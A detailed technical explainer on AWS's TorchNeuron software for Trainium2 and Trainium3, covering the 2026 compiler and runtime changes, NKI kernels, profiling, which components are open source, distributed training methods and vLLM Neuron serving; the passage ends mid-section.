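The order of the instructions greatly affects speed. At the peak rates AWS gives for a Trainium2 chip, the arithmetic for this layer takes 1.6 microseconds and the transfers to and from HBM take 3.3 microseconds. If the chip fetched and multiplied each tile before fetching the next, the total would be 4.9 microseconds. If it fetches the next tile of W during each multiplication, the total is close to 3.3 microseconds. The compiler can't reduce the time below that, because all of W has to be transferred from HBM once in any order.

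The same calculation shows why small batches use the chip poorly. With 32 rows instead of 128, the layer needs a quarter of the arithmetic, but W is the same size, so the transfers still take about 3.0 microseconds.

### The compiler's 2026 changes

The code generator is the part of the compiler that writes the final instructions, and on 7 July AWS made a redesigned version the default for Trn2 and Trn3. In the same release, the compiler began planning transfers from HBM earlier in compilation, so that more of them overlap with arithmetic. AWS says the new code generator improves performance but gives no figure. TorchNeuron's public beta came three months later, so its users start with the new generator. Speed measurements of Trainium from before July don't reflect it.

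The faster compilation in the October release mainly helps `torch.compile` models whose layers differ from one another, such as those that process both images and text. Many of the largest figures in the release notes are for one step of compilation on one kind of model. For example, AWS says that instruction scheduling became up to 67 times faster on a large mixture-of-experts graph. Such improvements can make little difference to other users. One from May cut a memory-planning step from 1,586 seconds to 42 on the worst-affected customer's model, but reduced total compile time across Amazon's benchmarks by an average of 1.4%.

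Another October change affects results. When a program converts an integer to a narrower type, the compiler now wraps values that don't fit, as PyTorch does on a CPU. Before, it replaced them with the nearest value the type could hold:

```python
x = torch.tensor([100, 200, 300], dtype=torch.int32, device="neuron")
x.to(torch.int8)
# before October: [100, 127, 127]
# since October:  [100, -56, 44]
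```

The new behaviour is right for PyTorch code, but a program written for the older software may have relied on the limit without its author noticing. Such a program will now produce different numbers without raising an error. Calling `x.clamp(-128, 127)` before the conversion restores the old result on any device.

64-bit integers are still a problem because the Neuron Compiler converts operations on them to 32 bits by default. PyTorch uses 64-bit integers by default for whole numbers, including token IDs and positions in a tensor. After the conversion, the largest number that fits is 2,147,483,647, which is more than enough for token IDs but too small for a large hash or a timestamp in milliseconds.

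In August, AWS added a setting for native 64-bit operations, `--native-int64=enabled`, and planned to make it the default in October. It then postponed the change to Neuron 2.34. At the same time, AWS plans to stop silently converting integers in operations that have no native integer version, such as matrix multiplication and powers. Using integers in those operations would cause an error instead, so some programs that compile under Neuron 2.33 may fail after an upgrade. To keep the old behaviour, users can set `--native-int64=disabled` and `--implicit-integer-downcast=all`.

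AWS says in its overview of TorchNeuron that 64-bit integers run "natively for supported operations", which doesn't match the compiler's default. TorchNeuron may override that default when it calls the compiler. Anyone who needs large integers should first test a few values above the 32-bit limit.

The October notes also list 14 fixes in a category called "compiler bug", separate from the fixes for failed compilations. Most of these bugs gave wrong results. In one, attention returned "not a number" when a mask hid an entire row, which can happen with padded text. In another, `torch.prod`, which multiplies the numbers in a tensor, gave wrong answers for some inputs. A compiler bug can therefore make TorchNeuron return wrong results even when TorchNeuron's own code is correct.

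### How the runtime loads and starts a NEFF

A NEFF contains machine instructions for the engines, a description of the input and output tensors, and "pseudo instructions" that the runtime has to complete. AWS's *Developer Guide* for the runtime describes what happens when a framework loads one:

1. The runtime reads the file and checks that it is valid.
2. It replaces the pseudo instructions with real ones and writes the descriptors that tell the chip's transfer hardware what to copy where.
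3. Its lowest layer reserves memory and programs the engines, with the Neuron Driver giving it access to the hardware.

The program can then run repeatedly with different tensors. In October, AWS made loading up to 6.7 times faster for large NEFFs. This should help users of `torch.compile` most, since eager mode produces many small NEFFs.

A framework used to start a loaded program by calling `nrt_execute`, which normally waited for the chip to finish. In the older "implicit" asynchronous mode, which AWS removed in July, the call returned immediately, but the mode tied computation and data transfer together. Reading a tensor therefore waited for all pending work, according to AWS's *Neuron Runtime Async APIs*. If training steps 10, 11 and 12 were queued, a program that wanted the loss from step 10 got it only after step 12 finished.

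The newer functions make the order explicit. `nrta_execute_schedule` puts a program in a queue and returns a sequence number. Each NeuronCore has one queue for computation, two for copying tensors to and from the host, and three for communication between chips. In the example, the framework can use step 10's sequence number to wait for that step to finish, then copy the loss while the chip works on step 11. Errors are also easier to trace because each request has its own status, whereas in the implicit mode an error came up at the next call that waited.

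Developers who call the runtime from their own C++ code have to rewrite those calls, including the code that handles a full queue. PyTorch users only have to install a framework version that supports the new functions, according to AWS's *How to migrate from implicit async mode to explicit async APIs*. AWS lists eager mode as one intended use of the new functions.

The shared layers can complicate an upgrade. Users install TorchNeuron with `pip`, but AWS distributes the runtime and driver as operating-system packages, so updating one doesn't update the others. The driver and runtime library also have separate version numbers, and Neuron Driver 2.29 works only with runtime library 2.33 or later.

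### Writing a kernel in NKI

The compiler sometimes plans an operation poorly, for example by writing a large intermediate result to HBM when a better arrangement of tiles would keep it on the chip. NKI lets a programmer choose the tiles, engines and memory for that operation. Its higher-level interface, `nki.language`, resembles NumPy, and `nki.isa` gives access to the chip's individual instructions.

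NKI has its own compiler, which handles one kernel at a time. Kernels skip the first three stages of the Neuron Compiler and enter at the last. AWS's *About the NKI Compiler* says that Amazon used to insert kernels into the rest of the model earlier, and moved this step later to make the kernels' performance more predictable. As a result, the Neuron Compiler probably can't merge a neighbouring operator into a kernel, so the programmer has to write that operator into the kernel by hand.

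The kernel below squares a tensor with up to 128 rows. PyTorch can do this perfectly well without NKI, but the example has the main parts of a real kernel:

```python
import torch
import nki
import nki.isa as nisa
import nki.language as nl
from torch_neuronx import nki_op

@nki.jit
def square_kernel(x, out):
    a = nl.ndarray(x.shape, dtype=x.dtype, buffer=nl.sbuf)
    b = nl.ndarray(x.shape, dtype=x.dtype, buffer=nl.sbuf)
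    nisa.dma_copy(dst=a, src=x)                  # HBM to SBUF
    nisa.tensor_tensor(dst=b, data1=a, data2=a, op=nl.multiply)
    nisa.dma_copy(dst=out, src=b)                # SBUF to HBM

@nki_op("mylib::square", mutates_args={})
def square(x: torch.Tensor) -> torch.Tensor:
    out = torch.empty_like(x)
    square_kernel(x, out)
    return out
```

The `@nki.jit` decorator passes the function to the NKI Compiler. The compiler runs the function once as ordinary Python and records the `nisa` calls, which become instructions for the chip. A `print` in the kernel therefore runs during compilation and can show a tensor's shape but not its values. NKI's `device_print` function prints the values.

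`@nki_op` registers the kernel as a PyTorch operator named `mylib::square`. The model can then call `square(x)` both in eager mode and in compiled code.

This is enough for inference but not for training, because PyTorch can't see inside the kernel to derive its gradient. PyTorch raises an error if a program trains with a custom operator that has no gradient function, so the programmer has to supply one. The derivative of x² is 2x:

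```python
def save_input(ctx, inputs, output):
    ctx.save_for_backward(inputs[0])

def backward(ctx, grad):
    (x,) = ctx.saved_tensors
    return 2 * x * grad

square.register_autograd(backward, setup_context=save_input)
```

PyTorch calls `save_input` right after the forward pass. According to the PyTorch forum post *Custom Ops Under torch.compile*, this function receives the finished output, so the kernel doesn't run a second time. Here `backward` uses standard operators, but for an operation as computationally intensive as attention, it would usually need its own NKI kernel.

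PyTorch doesn't automatically check whether the formula is right, so if someone writes `x * grad` and forgets the 2, training runs without an error but with the wrong gradients. PyTorch's `gradcheck` tool tests for such mistakes, but its default settings assume 64-bit floating-point numbers, which TorchNeuron runs as 32-bit. It's easier to write the same function in plain PyTorch, run it on the CPU and compare the gradients.

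Many users never need to write a kernel. The Neuron Compiler automatically inserts NKI kernels for common operations, and Amazon's NKI Library has more that a model can call like ordinary functions. The October release added 25 experimental kernels, each with a plain PyTorch version for comparison. One implements FlashAttention-2, a method for computing attention without storing the full matrix of attention weights. AWS describes it as a forward kernel for Trn3, so it isn't enough for training alone.

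Kernels need more maintenance than PyTorch code. Amazon released NKI 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 between July and October. In August, it deprecated `nl.dynamic_range`, a loop that runs on the chip, but it still teaches the loop in its introduction to NKI. In October, `matmul_mxfp8`, the 8-bit matrix multiplication in Amazon's *NKI Library*, switched to a different number format, which changes its results without raising an error. Amazon distributes a copy of the library with its compiler. Installing the newer package from GitHub replaces that copy, but Amazon doesn't guarantee that the new kernels work with the latest compiler.

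A kernel must use the same number of physical NeuronCores per logical core as the rest of the model. Until October, code with a mismatch could compile normally and give wrong results. The compiler now stops with the error `NCC_EVRF066`.

### Finding the line behind a slow operation

Before writing a kernel, a programmer needs to know which operation is slow. PyTorch's standard tool for this is `torch.profiler`, which records what a program does and when. On Trainium, users pass it a `NeuronConfig` object and view the recording in Neuron Explorer.

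Neuron Explorer links the several levels of the recording. If one operation on the chip takes 40 milliseconds when its neighbours take 2, the programmer can trace it to the ATen operator that caused it, then to the PyTorch call, and finally to the line of Python. The chip's timeline helps to explain the delay. If the Tensor Engine is idle while data arrives from HBM, the operation is waiting for memory, and faster multiplication wouldn't help.

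Neuron Explorer's source viewer stays empty for hand-written kernels unless the user has compiled them with debug information. In a compiled model, the link between chip events and source lines can be less exact, because one event may combine several operators from different lines.

Neuron Explorer can trace memory use as well as time. Since October, it has been able to show which lines of Python code reserved memory on the chip, if the user also records a memory snapshot. AWS suggests this for eager-mode programs that run out of memory.

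In July, AWS added source links to the system timeline and support for profiling eager mode and `torch.compile`. At that time, native PyTorch profiling was still available only to members of TorchNeuron's private beta.

### Which layers are open source

Amazon's statements about whether the lower layers are open source don't fully agree. Its product page for Neuron calls a broad list of components "fully open-sourced", but AWS's *Neuron Open Source Repositories and Contribution* links to code for only some of them.

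| Component | Amazon's product page | Amazon's repository list | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| TorchNeuron | Open source | `aws-neuron/torch-neuronx` | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| NKI Library | Open source | `aws-neuron/nki-library` | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| NKI Compiler | Open source | Missing | Unclear |
| Neuron Compiler (`neuronx-cc`) | Not in the open-source list | Missing | Closed |
| Neuron Runtime (`libnrt`) | Not in the open-source list | Missing | Closed, with public header files |
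| Neuron Driver | Open source | Missing | Probably open, but not for contributions |
| Neuron Explorer | Open source | Missing | Probably only the user interface |

The NKI Compiler is the hardest component to classify as open or closed source. In December 2025, AWS called it open source while it was still in private beta. *AWS to Open Source SDK for Optimizing AI Processor Performance*, a Techstrong article, reported that AWS planned to release NKI under an open-source licence from the first quarter of 2026. Amazon's introduction to NKI now says the compiler's code is on GitHub, but the repository list includes only the kernels and code samples.

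The driver's package, `aws-neuronx-dkms`, uses a Linux system that normally builds drivers from source on the user's machine, which fits Amazon's description of the driver as open. But AWS distributes the runtime as a compiled library, `libnrt.so`, with the header files a C++ program needs to call it. AWS describes all of Neuron Explorer as open source in one paragraph of its product page, but elsewhere on the page describes only the user interface that way.

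Even if all of NKI is open, the last step of compilation isn't. Amazon says that the NKI Compiler produces an intermediate format, which the back end of the Neuron Compiler turns into instructions. This contradicts its claim that NKI's open code shows how compilation works "from the Python code to the final hardware instructions".

This limits what outsiders can fix. If a model gives wrong results, a developer can read TorchNeuron's code and check the StableHLO it produces. If the StableHLO is correct, the fault is in a lower layer, most likely the Neuron Compiler, and the developer has to report it to Amazon and work around it until a fix is released.

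## How does it spread training across many chips?

TorchNeuron treats each NeuronCore as a separate device and handles communication between the devices. PyTorch's own tools divide the model and the data among them, so a training script can use the same distributed functions on Trainium as on Nvidia GPUs. The user still has to choose a division that suits Trainium, because a Trainium server has more devices than a typical GPU server and each one is smaller.

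### Why one chip isn't enough

Training with AdamW in 32-bit numbers takes 16 bytes per parameter: 4 for the parameter, 4 for its gradient and 4 for each of the optimizer's two running averages. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs 128 GB, more than the 96 GB on a Trainium2 chip. That total doesn't include activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass keeps for the backward pass.

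Training on one chip would also take too long. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.2 × 10²³ operations. One Trainium2 chip running constantly at its peak 16-bit speed would need 34 years. Large language models often require thousands of chips, according to the Amazon paper *Distributed Training of Large Language Models on AWS Trainium*.

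### Physical and logical NeuronCores

AWS's *Trainium2 Architecture* gives eight physical NeuronCores per chip. The `trn2.48xlarge` instance has 16 chips, so it has 128 physical cores and 1,536 GB of HBM. Software can address these cores singly or in pairs:

| Setting | Devices that PyTorch sees | HBM |
|---|---|---|
| `NEURON_LOGICAL_NC_CONFIG=1` | 128 | 24 GB for every two devices |
| `NEURON_LOGICAL_NC_CONFIG=2` | 64 | 24 GB for each device |

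The numbers follow from the chip's layout. As AWS explains, each chip has four 24 GB banks of HBM, and two physical cores share each bank. With the setting at 2, those two cores form one logical core with a single address space, so they can exchange data without using the network. The compiler's `--lnc` option must have the same value.

An Nvidia server often has eight GPUs with 80 GB or more each. A `trn2.48xlarge` has more memory in total than eight 80 GB GPUs, but each logical core has less than one of those GPUs, so a model that fits on one GPU may not fit on one logical core. Larger logical cores would help. SemiAnalysis' *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* reported in December 2025 that Amazon planned a setting of 8 for mid-2026, which would present a whole chip as one device. AWS's highlights for the October release mention only settings of 1 and 2.

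### Collective operations

Cores that train one model together have to exchange parameters, gradients or activations. They do this with collective operations, in which every core in a group takes part. Suppose core 0 holds the numbers [1, 2] and core 1 holds [3, 4]:

| Operation | Core 0 ends with | Core 1 ends with |
|---|---|---|
| All-reduce (sum) | [4, 6] | [4, 6] |
| All-gather | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [1, 2, 3, 4] |
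| Reduce-scatter (sum) | [4] | [6] |
| All-to-all | [1, 3] | [2, 4] |

A reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather gives the same result as an all-reduce.

PyTorch programs call these operations through the `torch.distributed` module. On Nvidia GPUs, the module normally passes the calls to Nvidia's communication library, NCCL. On Trainium, it passes them to TorchNeuron, which has its own communication operators. PyTorch's higher-level tools also use `torch.distributed`, so they can work on Trainium without separate versions.

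### Copying the model with DDP

Distributed Data Parallel (DDP), the simplest method, keeps a full copy of the model on every core and averages the gradients with an all-reduce. A 1-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB of each logical core's 24 GB, leaving 8 GB for activations and other data.

The user starts one process per core and gives each process its own part of the dataset, usually with PyTorch's `DistributedSampler`. The total batch size grows with the number of processes. If a script uses 32 examples per process, 64 processes train on 2,048 examples per step, while eight GPUs would train on 256. The user may have to lower the batch size per process or adjust the learning rate to get comparable results.

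### Dividing the model with FSDP

Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP) divides this training state across cores instead of copying it to each one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, splitting 128 GB across 64 logical cores puts 2 GB on each, not counting activations.

```python
from torch.distributed.device_mesh import init_device_mesh
from torch.distributed.fsdp import fully_shard

mesh = init_device_mesh("neuron", (64,))

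with torch.device("meta"):            # shapes only, no values
    model = MyModel()
for layer in model.layers:
    fully_shard(layer, mesh=mesh)
fully_shard(model, mesh=mesh)

model.to_empty(device="neuron")       # reserve this core's share
model.init_weights()                  # the model's own method
optimizer = torch.optim.AdamW(model.parameters())
```

On a `trn2.48xlarge`, this command starts the 64 processes:

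```bash
NEURON_LOGICAL_NC_CONFIG=2 torchrun --nproc-per-node=64 train.py
```

The usual line `MyModel().to("neuron")` would fail here because it would try to put all the parameters on every core, and they take up 32 GB before training starts. The code above creates the model without values, divides it, and only then reserves memory.

A training step goes as follows:

1. Before a layer runs, an all-gather collects its parameters from all 64 cores.
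2. Each core runs the layer on its own examples, then frees the parameters that belong to other cores.
3. In the backward pass, the cores gather the layer's parameters again and compute its gradients.
4. A reduce-scatter averages the gradients and leaves each core with those for its own share.
5. Each core's optimizer updates only that share.

Memory use therefore rises above 2 GB during the step. If the model has 32 equal layers, each has about 250 million parameters, so a gathered layer takes 1 GB in 32-bit numbers or 0.5 GB in bfloat16. FSDP often fetches the next layer early, so two gathered layers may be in memory at once.

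Activations can take more space than that. For one text of 8,192 tokens, with 4,096 16-bit numbers per token, a single tensor takes up 67 MB, and each layer produces many. TorchNeuron supports activation checkpointing, which can keep only the input to each layer and recompute the rest during the backward pass. The inputs to 32 layers take up 2.1 GB. Recomputing the rest adds roughly one forward pass to each step.

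FSDP also needs more communication than DDP. With 16-bit numbers, the parameters and gradients take up 16 GB each. Each core receives close to 48 GB per step with FSDP (two all-gathers and a reduce-scatter) and about 32 GB with DDP, if the all-reduce is efficient.

AWS lists support for several versions of FSDP:

| Version | How it differs |
|---|---|
| FSDP v1 | Joins the parameters of each wrapped part of the model into one long tensor and splits that |
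| FSDP v2 | Splits each parameter separately; the code above uses this version |
| SimpleFSDP | Designed for `torch.compile`, so that the compiler can see the communication and schedule computation around it |
| HSDP (Hybrid Sharded Data Parallel) | Divides the model within a group of cores and copies it across groups |

HSDP is useful with several servers. On four `trn2.48xlarge` instances, a user can split the model across the 64 logical cores in each instance, so that each instance holds a full copy. The all-gathers stay within an instance, and only gradients cross the network between instances. Each core holds 2 GB of training state, compared with 0.5 GB under ordinary FSDP over all 256 cores.

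The network is much slower than each chip's HBM. According to Lockwood's online notes on Trainium2, a Trn2 instance has 3.2 terabits per second of network bandwidth. That is 25 GB per second for each chip, less than a hundredth of its HBM bandwidth.

### Splitting a layer with tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism divides the matrices inside a layer, which helps when a single layer is too large or slow for one core. Take the earlier two-layer network, Y = relu(XW₁)W₂, where W₁ is 1024 × 4096 and W₂ is 4096 × 10. With four cores, each gets 1,024 columns of W₁ and the matching 1,024 rows of W₂. Core i computes

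Yᵢ = relu(XW₁ᵢ)W₂ᵢ

The four results add up to Y, so the forward pass needs only one all-reduce, on a 32 × 10 matrix for a batch of 32. The split works because `relu` treats each column independently. If the programmer split W₁ by rows instead, the cores would have to add their results before applying `relu`.

PyTorch keeps track of such splits with DTensor, which records whether each device has a slice, a full copy, or a partial result that still needs adding up. DeviceMesh arranges the devices in a grid, so that a program can combine methods. If the network's two matrices are standard linear layers called `up` and `down`, the code looks like this:

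```python
from torch.distributed.tensor.parallel import (
    parallelize_module, ColwiseParallel, RowwiseParallel)

mesh = init_device_mesh("neuron", (16, 4), mesh_dim_names=("dp", "tp"))

parallelize_module(model, mesh["tp"], {
    "up": ColwiseParallel(),
    "down": RowwiseParallel(),
})
fully_shard(model, mesh=mesh["dp"])
```

This arranges 64 cores as 16 groups of four. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within each group, and FSDP divides the resulting pieces across the 16 groups.

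AWS says that users have to specify the number of cores for tensor parallelism, but that FSDP needs no configuration changes. If the program doesn't pass a mesh, FSDP uses all the workers. The right number of cores for tensor parallelism depends on the model. Attention layers usually split by "head", one of several attention calculations that run side by side, so a layer with 32 heads divides evenly over four cores but not over 64.

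Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) recommends trying data parallelism first, then tensor parallelism, then pipeline parallelism. It also advises keeping tensor parallelism within one server, because every layer needs an all-reduce. On Trainium2, a tensor-parallel group of four fits on one chip, which has four logical cores when its physical cores are paired.

For very long texts, Argonne suggests splitting the text across devices, a technique called sequence or context parallelism. AWS's overview of TorchNeuron doesn't list it among the supported training techniques, so a team that relies on it should test it before moving to Trainium.

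### Putting layers in a pipeline

Pipeline parallelism gives each core, or group of cores, a block of consecutive layers called a stage. A 32-layer model might have four stages of eight layers. If the whole batch went through at once, three of the four stages would always be idle, so PyTorch splits the batch into microbatches. While stage 2 works on the first microbatch, stage 1 can start the next.

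Some waiting remains at the start and end of each step. With p equally fast stages and m microbatches, each stage is idle for this fraction of the time:

(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

Each stage in a four-stage pipeline is idle 43% of the time with four microbatches and 16% of the time with 16. TorchNeuron supports PyTorch's `ScheduleGPipe`, which runs all the forward passes before the backward passes, and `Schedule1F1B`, which alternates between them once the pipeline is full. Both have the same idle time in this simple model, but `Schedule1F1B` uses less memory. With 16 microbatches, its first stage stores activations for at most four at a time instead of all 16.

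The user chooses where to split the model, which schedule to use, and how many microbatches to run. On Trainium, AWS also requires EFA (Elastic Fabric Adapter), Amazon's network hardware for linking servers, even when all the stages are on one server. The user must set it up with RDMA (remote direct memory access), which transfers data between devices' memories without passing it through the main processors. GPUs in the same server can usually exchange data without a network adapter, so a pipeline script that works on a single GPU server may fail on a single Trainium server until someone configures EFA.

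The October release also changed how EFA accesses the chip's memory. If a working setup breaks after the upgrade, users can restore the previous method with `NEURON_RT_ENABLE_P2P=1`.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. This reduces arithmetic but not memory, because every expert's parameters have to be stored. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has nearly 120 billion parameters, though each token uses only about 5 billion. At 16 bytes per parameter, training needs about 1.9 TB of memory, more than the 1.5 TB in a `trn2.48xlarge`.

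Suppose a layer has four experts and the router sends each of eight tokens to one expert. Experts A, B, C and D receive 5, 1, 0 and 2 tokens. The layer then works in three steps:

1. Dispatch sorts the tokens by expert. If the experts are on different cores, an all-to-all sends each token to the right core.
2. A grouped matrix multiplication, `torch._grouped_mm`, multiplies each group of tokens by its own expert's parameters in a single call, instead of one small call per expert.
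3. Combine returns the results to their original cores and order. If a token went to several experts, it also adds up their outputs, weighted by the router's scores.

The next batch might split 2, 2, 3 and 1. On one core, the input's shape stays the same, because there are still eight rows and the group sizes are ordinary data. But if one core has A and B and another has C and D, the input shape changes on each core. The first receives six tokens from the first batch and four from the next. The Neuron Compiler needs fixed shapes, so a program has to reserve room for the largest number of tokens it allows and leave some of that room unused.

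AWS added collectives for uneven amounts of data in August, and in October extended the all-to-all version across both racks of a Trn3 UltraServer. These collectives let cores exchange different numbers of tokens, but the compiler still needs fixed shapes. For how MoE operations behave under `torch.compile`, AWS's overview links to its notes on graph breaks, so a compiled MoE model may run as several graphs.

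TorchNeuron supports three MoE families: DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Qwen3. AWS tells users to train them with TorchTitan Neuron.

### TorchTitan Neuron

PyTorch's TorchTitan library handles FSDP, tensor parallelism, pipeline parallelism and context parallelism, and it saves checkpoints. Users set the number of devices for each method in one configuration file, and TorchTitan creates the device groups, according to a PyTorch article on training with AMD's GPUs. *TorchTitan Update* (Simpson, 2026) describes how, by October 2026, the library also covered post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant.

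TorchTitan Neuron, Amazon's fork (separate copy) of this code, adds Trainium support through TorchNeuron. Its tutorials cover Llama, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS models. Amazon publishes the fork under TorchTitan's BSD 3-Clause licence. Since October, Amazon has also offered container images (packaged software environments) with PyTorch 2.14 and TorchTitan preinstalled.

AWS says on its product page that TorchTitan works on Trainium "without modification", but Amazon wouldn't need the fork if that were true of the original code. The claim makes more sense if it means that users don't have to edit anything once they have installed the fork.

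TorchNeuron's design explains why TorchTitan needs some changes. The original TorchTitan compiles models with TorchInductor by default, so a Trainium version has to select the Neuron backend. The original has also used a Triton kernel to sort tokens for MoE layers, and Trainium can't run that kernel. To log the percentage of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves, TorchTitan looks up the peak in a list. For chips not on the list, it has used the figure for Nvidia's A100 GPU, which is 312 trillion operations per second. A paired Trainium2 core peaks at about 167 trillion, so the log would show little more than half the true percentage.

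Forks are common for this kind of software. PyTorch's *torchtitan* page also lists one for AMD GPUs. But users of Amazon's fork have to wait for Amazon to bring over new features. The same page recommends the latest nightly build of PyTorch for TorchTitan's newest features, while TorchNeuron supports only the 2.13 and 2.14 releases. A new TorchTitan training method may therefore work on GPUs well before it works on Trainium.

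## Which models, libraries and workloads were supported at launch?

At launch, TorchNeuron ran on Trainium2 and Trainium3 with PyTorch 2.13 and 2.14. Whether it supported a particular model is harder to answer, because Amazon's use of "supported" covers different amounts of work:

| Kind of support | What Amazon has done | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator coverage | Written Trainium code for the operators in the model | State-space models such as Mamba |
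| Testing | Run the model and checked that it works | DeepSeek models, for training |
| Recipe | Tested the model and published settings for running it | GPT-OSS, for serving |

AWS says language, vision, video, multimodal and state-space models run on TorchNeuron because it implements the operators "these models are built from". Operator coverage is good evidence that a model will start, but the compiler can still fail on it, as it did with Mamba until the October release. Simpson opens the launch post with a wider range, including world models (which predict how an environment will change) and structure-prediction models, neither of which is in AWS's list of architectures.

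Amazon has presumably tested the three mixture-of-experts families that AWS names as supported. Amazon Science describes an evaluation process driven by AI agents. For serving, AWS's *GPT-OSS Model Recipe* defines a supported feature as one that Amazon has "integrated and tested" for that model. A recipe also covers instance choice, configuration and performance advice, according to AWS's *Model Recipes*.

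A model supported for training isn't always supported for serving. A team can train a DeepSeek model with TorchTitan Neuron, but AWS has no DeepSeek recipe for vLLM Neuron, its main serving software. The October release did add experimental NKI kernels for DeepSeek-V3.2, which a team could use to build its own recipe.

### The support table

| Category | Item | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Trainium2, Trainium3 | Supported, in beta |
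| | First-generation Trainium, Inferentia, Inferentia2 | Not supported |
| PyTorch | 2.13, 2.14 | Supported |
| Python | 3.12, 3.13, 3.14 | Supported |
| Operating systems | Ubuntu 24.04 and 26.04 | Ready-made machine images with PyTorch 2.14 |
| | Amazon Linux 2023 | No ready-made TorchNeuron image |
| | Amazon Linux 2 | Dropped in Neuron 2.33 |
| Hugging Face libraries | Transformers, Diffusers, PEFT, Accelerate | AWS says they run |
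| Training | TorchTitan Neuron | Tutorials for Llama, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS |
| Serving | vLLM Neuron | Beta, with recipes for Llama 3, GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models |
| | vLLM Omni Neuron | Beta, for two Wan2.2 video models |
| | SGLang-Neuron | Public preview since 12 November, after the launch |

The Python requirement may force an upgrade, since an environment built on Python 3.10 or 3.11 won't work. For Amazon Linux 2023, AWS's *Install PyTorch via Deep Learning AMI* offers only an older image with PyTorch 2.9 and XLA. (An AMI, or Amazon Machine Image, is a disk image with the software already installed.) AWS publishes its October containers only on Ubuntu 26.04.

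### How many operators TorchNeuron covers

AWS keeps a compatibility table for TorchNeuron with the status of each PyTorch function and the number formats each operator accepts, but its overview doesn't give a total number of operators. For the older XLA-based package, AWS's *PyTorch Neuron (torch-neuronx)* lists 41 operators, while PyTorch has more than 2,000, counting every variant.

The short list makes the older package look weaker than it was. It includes matrix multiplication, softmax and batch normalization, but not layer normalization, which BERT uses in every layer. Since users trained BERT on that package, either the list was incomplete or the software built missing operators from the ones it had. Layer normalization is easy to build this way. For a row of numbers x with mean μ and variance σ², it computes

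y = γ(x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where γ and β are parameters and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The 41 operators include sums, multiplication, division and square roots, which are enough for this formula.

A count of operators therefore isn't a good way to compare the two packages. A team needs to know whether TorchNeuron covers the operators in its own model, including the backward pass. PyTorch's profiler can list them on an ordinary computer:

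```python
from torch.profiler import profile, ProfilerActivity

with profile(activities=[ProfilerActivity.CPU]) as prof:
    loss_fn(model(inputs), targets).backward()

names = {event.key for event in prof.key_averages()}
print(sorted(n for n in names if n.startswith("aten::")))
```

The programmer can then look up each name in AWS's table. Some names need no entry there, such as `aten::linear`, a wrapper that PyTorch normally breaks into simpler operators, and a few operators that exist only on CPUs. The model's data type also matters, because an operator may accept 32-bit numbers but not 64-bit integers.

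### Hugging Face libraries

AWS lists four Hugging Face libraries that run on TorchNeuron:

- Transformers contains the code for thousands of published models, mostly language models.
- Diffusers does the same for models that generate images and video.
- PEFT ("parameter-efficient fine-tuning") adapts a finished model by training a small number of parameters.
- Accelerate places a model and its data on the available devices, so a training script may not need to name a chip.

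This differs greatly from the earlier Hugging Face route for Amazon's chips, which needed a special version of each large model. In March 2026, Hugging Face had distributed-training code only for Llama, Qwen3 and Granite, and the Granite version lacked pipeline parallelism. Other models could be trained if they compiled and fitted in the 16 GB of memory on each accelerator. At 16 bytes per parameter, that much memory limits a model to fewer than a billion parameters.

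With TorchNeuron, a programmer can use FSDP to split an ordinary Transformers model across devices, so large models no longer need a separate version written for Trainium. Models that call Triton kernels still need code changes.

PEFT is attractive on Trainium2 because each pair of cores has only 24 GB of memory. Full training of an 8-billion-parameter model needs 128 GB before activations. LoRA, a popular method in PEFT, leaves the original parameters unchanged, so they can stay in a 16-bit format and take up 16 GB. For each matrix W that the user selects, it adds the product of two thin matrices and trains only those:

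Y = X(W + AB)

If W is 4096 × 4096, A can be 4096 × 16 and B 16 × 4096. Together, A and B contain 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Only A and B need gradients and optimizer data, so the model may fit on one pair of cores if the batches are small enough.

### What vLLM Neuron adds

TorchNeuron can compile a model for inference, but a public service also has to accept requests, group them and manage memory. A team can write this layer itself around `torch.compile`, or it can use vLLM Neuron, Amazon's plug-in for the open-source server vLLM. One command starts the server:

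```bash
vllm serve meta-llama/Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct \
    --tensor-parallel-size 32 --max-num-batched-tokens 8192
```

The server accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, so existing client programs usually need only a new server address to connect to it. The command splits each layer's matrices across 32 cores. In a 16-bit format, the 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB, or about 4.4 GB per core.

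During start-up, the plug-in calls `torch.compile` for a fixed set of sizes, called buckets, and the server later pads each request to the smallest bucket that fits. Adding buckets reduces the arithmetic wasted on padding, but it lengthens the first start-up and uses more memory on the chip. The server splits prompts longer than its limit into pieces, so with the command above, it processes a prompt of 32,768 tokens in four passes.

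Continuous batching keeps the chip busy when answers have different lengths. If one user's answer takes 10 tokens and another's takes 500, the server gives the short answer's place to a new request as soon as the short answer is finished. On GPUs, vLLM can process new prompts and continue existing answers in the same batch. AWS's *How to use vLLM Neuron features in your deployment* explains that the Trainium version always does these jobs in separate batches.

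The plug-in also divides the KV cache into blocks. With 32 tokens per block, a 100-token conversation needs four blocks, whereas reserving room for 4,096 tokens would take 128. The number of blocks is fixed because the cache's size is part of the compiled program. By default, the cache can take at most 30% of the plug-in's memory budget, or about 6.5 GB if that budget is 90% of a 24 GB core. The server may therefore handle fewer long conversations than would fit in the free memory. Raising the limit too far can make compilation fail.

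### The switch from XLA to the native route

When AWS released vLLM Neuron in July 2026, the plug-in already used `torch.compile`, but it lowered graphs through an older process than TorchNeuron's. According to AWS's *Compilation*, the plug-in captured an FX graph, rewrote parts of it, used XLA to lower it to HLO, and passed the result to the Neuron Compiler.

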